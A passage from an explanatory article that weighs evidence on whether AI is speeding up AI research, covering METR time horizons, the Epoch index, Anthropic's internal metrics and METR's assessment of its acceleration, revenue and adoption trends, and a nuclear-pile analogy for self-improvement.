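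The doubling time also depends on the reliability required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's later figures for the same two Claude models. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80 per cent horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes. The models came out 73 days apart, so the doubling time is 57 days at 50 per cent reliability and 142 days at 80 per cent.

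METR then ran short of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a horizon that doubled every 89 days would reach 16 hours in April 2026, and one that doubled every 196 days would reach it in October. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That favours the faster rate, but METR can no longer tell from these tasks whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

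In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted models' time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The comparison covers models released up to that month, so it excludes most of the suspected acceleration.

### When a straight line is an exponential

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score began to rise faster in 2024 and has since risen at a roughly constant rate, about 14 points a year according to Epoch's September 2026 figures. This looks like linear growth, which would be much slower than the growth in METR's time horizons.

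The two measures agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, or roughly once every four months. Anthropic also gave a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the horizon's doubling time could keep shrinking only if the index rose faster and faster.

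Ord describes the same ambiguity in chess, where it is equally correct to call progress linear or exponential. Programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which some researchers take as evidence that progress is only linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth.

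It is not obvious what A in the growth equation should measure. Most tests record what share of a set of tasks a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is instead the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a score should depend on how much data and computing a system needed. Even people who agreed on a ranking of AI systems could disagree about how much better each one was than the next. Economists' models of self-improving AI often avoid the problem by using A for computing efficiency. Ord points out that these models then describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which might still be poor at work that nobody can score automatically.

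Taking logarithms cannot create or remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but other changes of scale can. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its success rate rises in a straight line and reaches 100 per cent after ten years. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 in year five, 100 in year nine and infinity in year ten. This average follows the growth equation with p = 2, but its singularity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

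Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from experience. Even if the horizon followed the hyperbola to December 2027, this would show only that the system had mastered a fairly narrow range of work.

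### What Anthropic counts

None of these curves shows what is driving progress. Most of the evidence about the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic, for example, has published several measures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
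| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 = 1 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's choice of next research step beats the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Anthropic mentions a weakness in each figure. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The comparison of research steps used 129 moments that the company had picked because the researcher went off course, and a Claude model judged the answers. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led.

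A share of code or research cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has to follow something like an S-curve whatever the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the last row and expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining research is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first quarter of it was.

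The 52-fold speed-up is evidence of superhuman research in this narrow task. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. But Claude started from code that could still be improved a great deal. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of a harder case. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 77 times, and let each run spend up to $10,000.

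GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500, and used this to find the budget at which AI and human researchers do equally well, which it called the expenditure horizon. The horizon was at most $3,300 for any model, and above it people were better value. The test covers one small project and leaves out the newest models, but an outside organisation ran it.

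### Whether AI has doubled the pace

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is close to the test this section began with. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The fuller text that METR read in private was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That text gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

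METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other evidence, METR thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

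Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI provides four-fifths of the increase, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling, though the uncertainty is easily wide enough to include one.

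Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with its estimate. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 45 per cent of the work twelvefold would make the whole about 1.7 times as fast.

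Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's unless the important inputs were something other than training compute, such as staff or compute for experiments.

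Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

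Anthropic changed its public position within a week. The safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated November 9 and concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. On November 10, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had meanwhile found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July.

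Growth may still be exponential after its pace doubles. If Anthropic's index rose by 14 points a year before and rises by 27 now, the time horizon would double about every two months instead of every four. Hyperbolic growth would require the pace to keep rising, and METR has published only one before-and-after comparison. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

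### Everyday research tasks

Naam thinks test scores give a misleading idea of what AI can do in a real laboratory. OpenAI has published AI's success rates on tasks its own researchers assign, and Google has released a similar chart. AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

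METR would not find a gap surprising. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It also times people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times as fast. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each.

Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If that continues, test scores could keep rising exponentially while the AI's contribution to research grows slowly. But five months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models vaguer and harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

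OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both that figure and Naam's come from data that OpenAI chose to collect and release.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a measure of AI progress that does not depend on the choice of benchmark. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The doubling time shrank each year, so revenue grew faster than exponentially.

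But Todd shows that this result could occur without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 45, 223 and 1,429, so it grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold. The growth rate keeps rising until it levels off near tenfold. The same can happen in any total whose parts grow at different rates, including an index that covers many skills.

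Adoption has moved much more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double. If it followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, half of all firms would be using AI a little over three years later. Slow adoption fits the long delays that followed earlier inventions, but the survey counts a firm as a user whether it has one chatbot or has reorganised all its work. The figure is also a poor guide to AI research, which depends on how a few laboratories use the technology.

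### Reading the loop as a nuclear pile

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was getting stronger but was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. This is compatible with METR's estimate, as Fermi's pile illustrates. Below the threshold, each outside neutron led to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions. If human researchers correspond to the outside neutrons, and AI multiplies the pace of their work by 1.7, then k is about 0.4. Even if AI had tripled the pace, k would be about 0.67, still below the threshold.

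The comparison is loose because nobody can count improvements as physicists count neutrons. Still, just as Fermi's team tracked the reciprocal of the neutron level, observers of AI could track the reciprocal of the factor by which AI speeds up research. That reciprocal was 1 when AI contributed nothing, and on these figures it is now about 0.6. Estimates made in the same way every few months would show whether it is still falling and how fast.

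Escape velocity remains untested because people still direct the research at every company that has published figures, and no finite run of data can confirm a singularity. METR's report does contain a hint about the generation time, which Ord wants laboratories to report. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Those dates are only a month or two apart, but the training runs may have overlapped, and the dates do not show how much each model helped to build the next.
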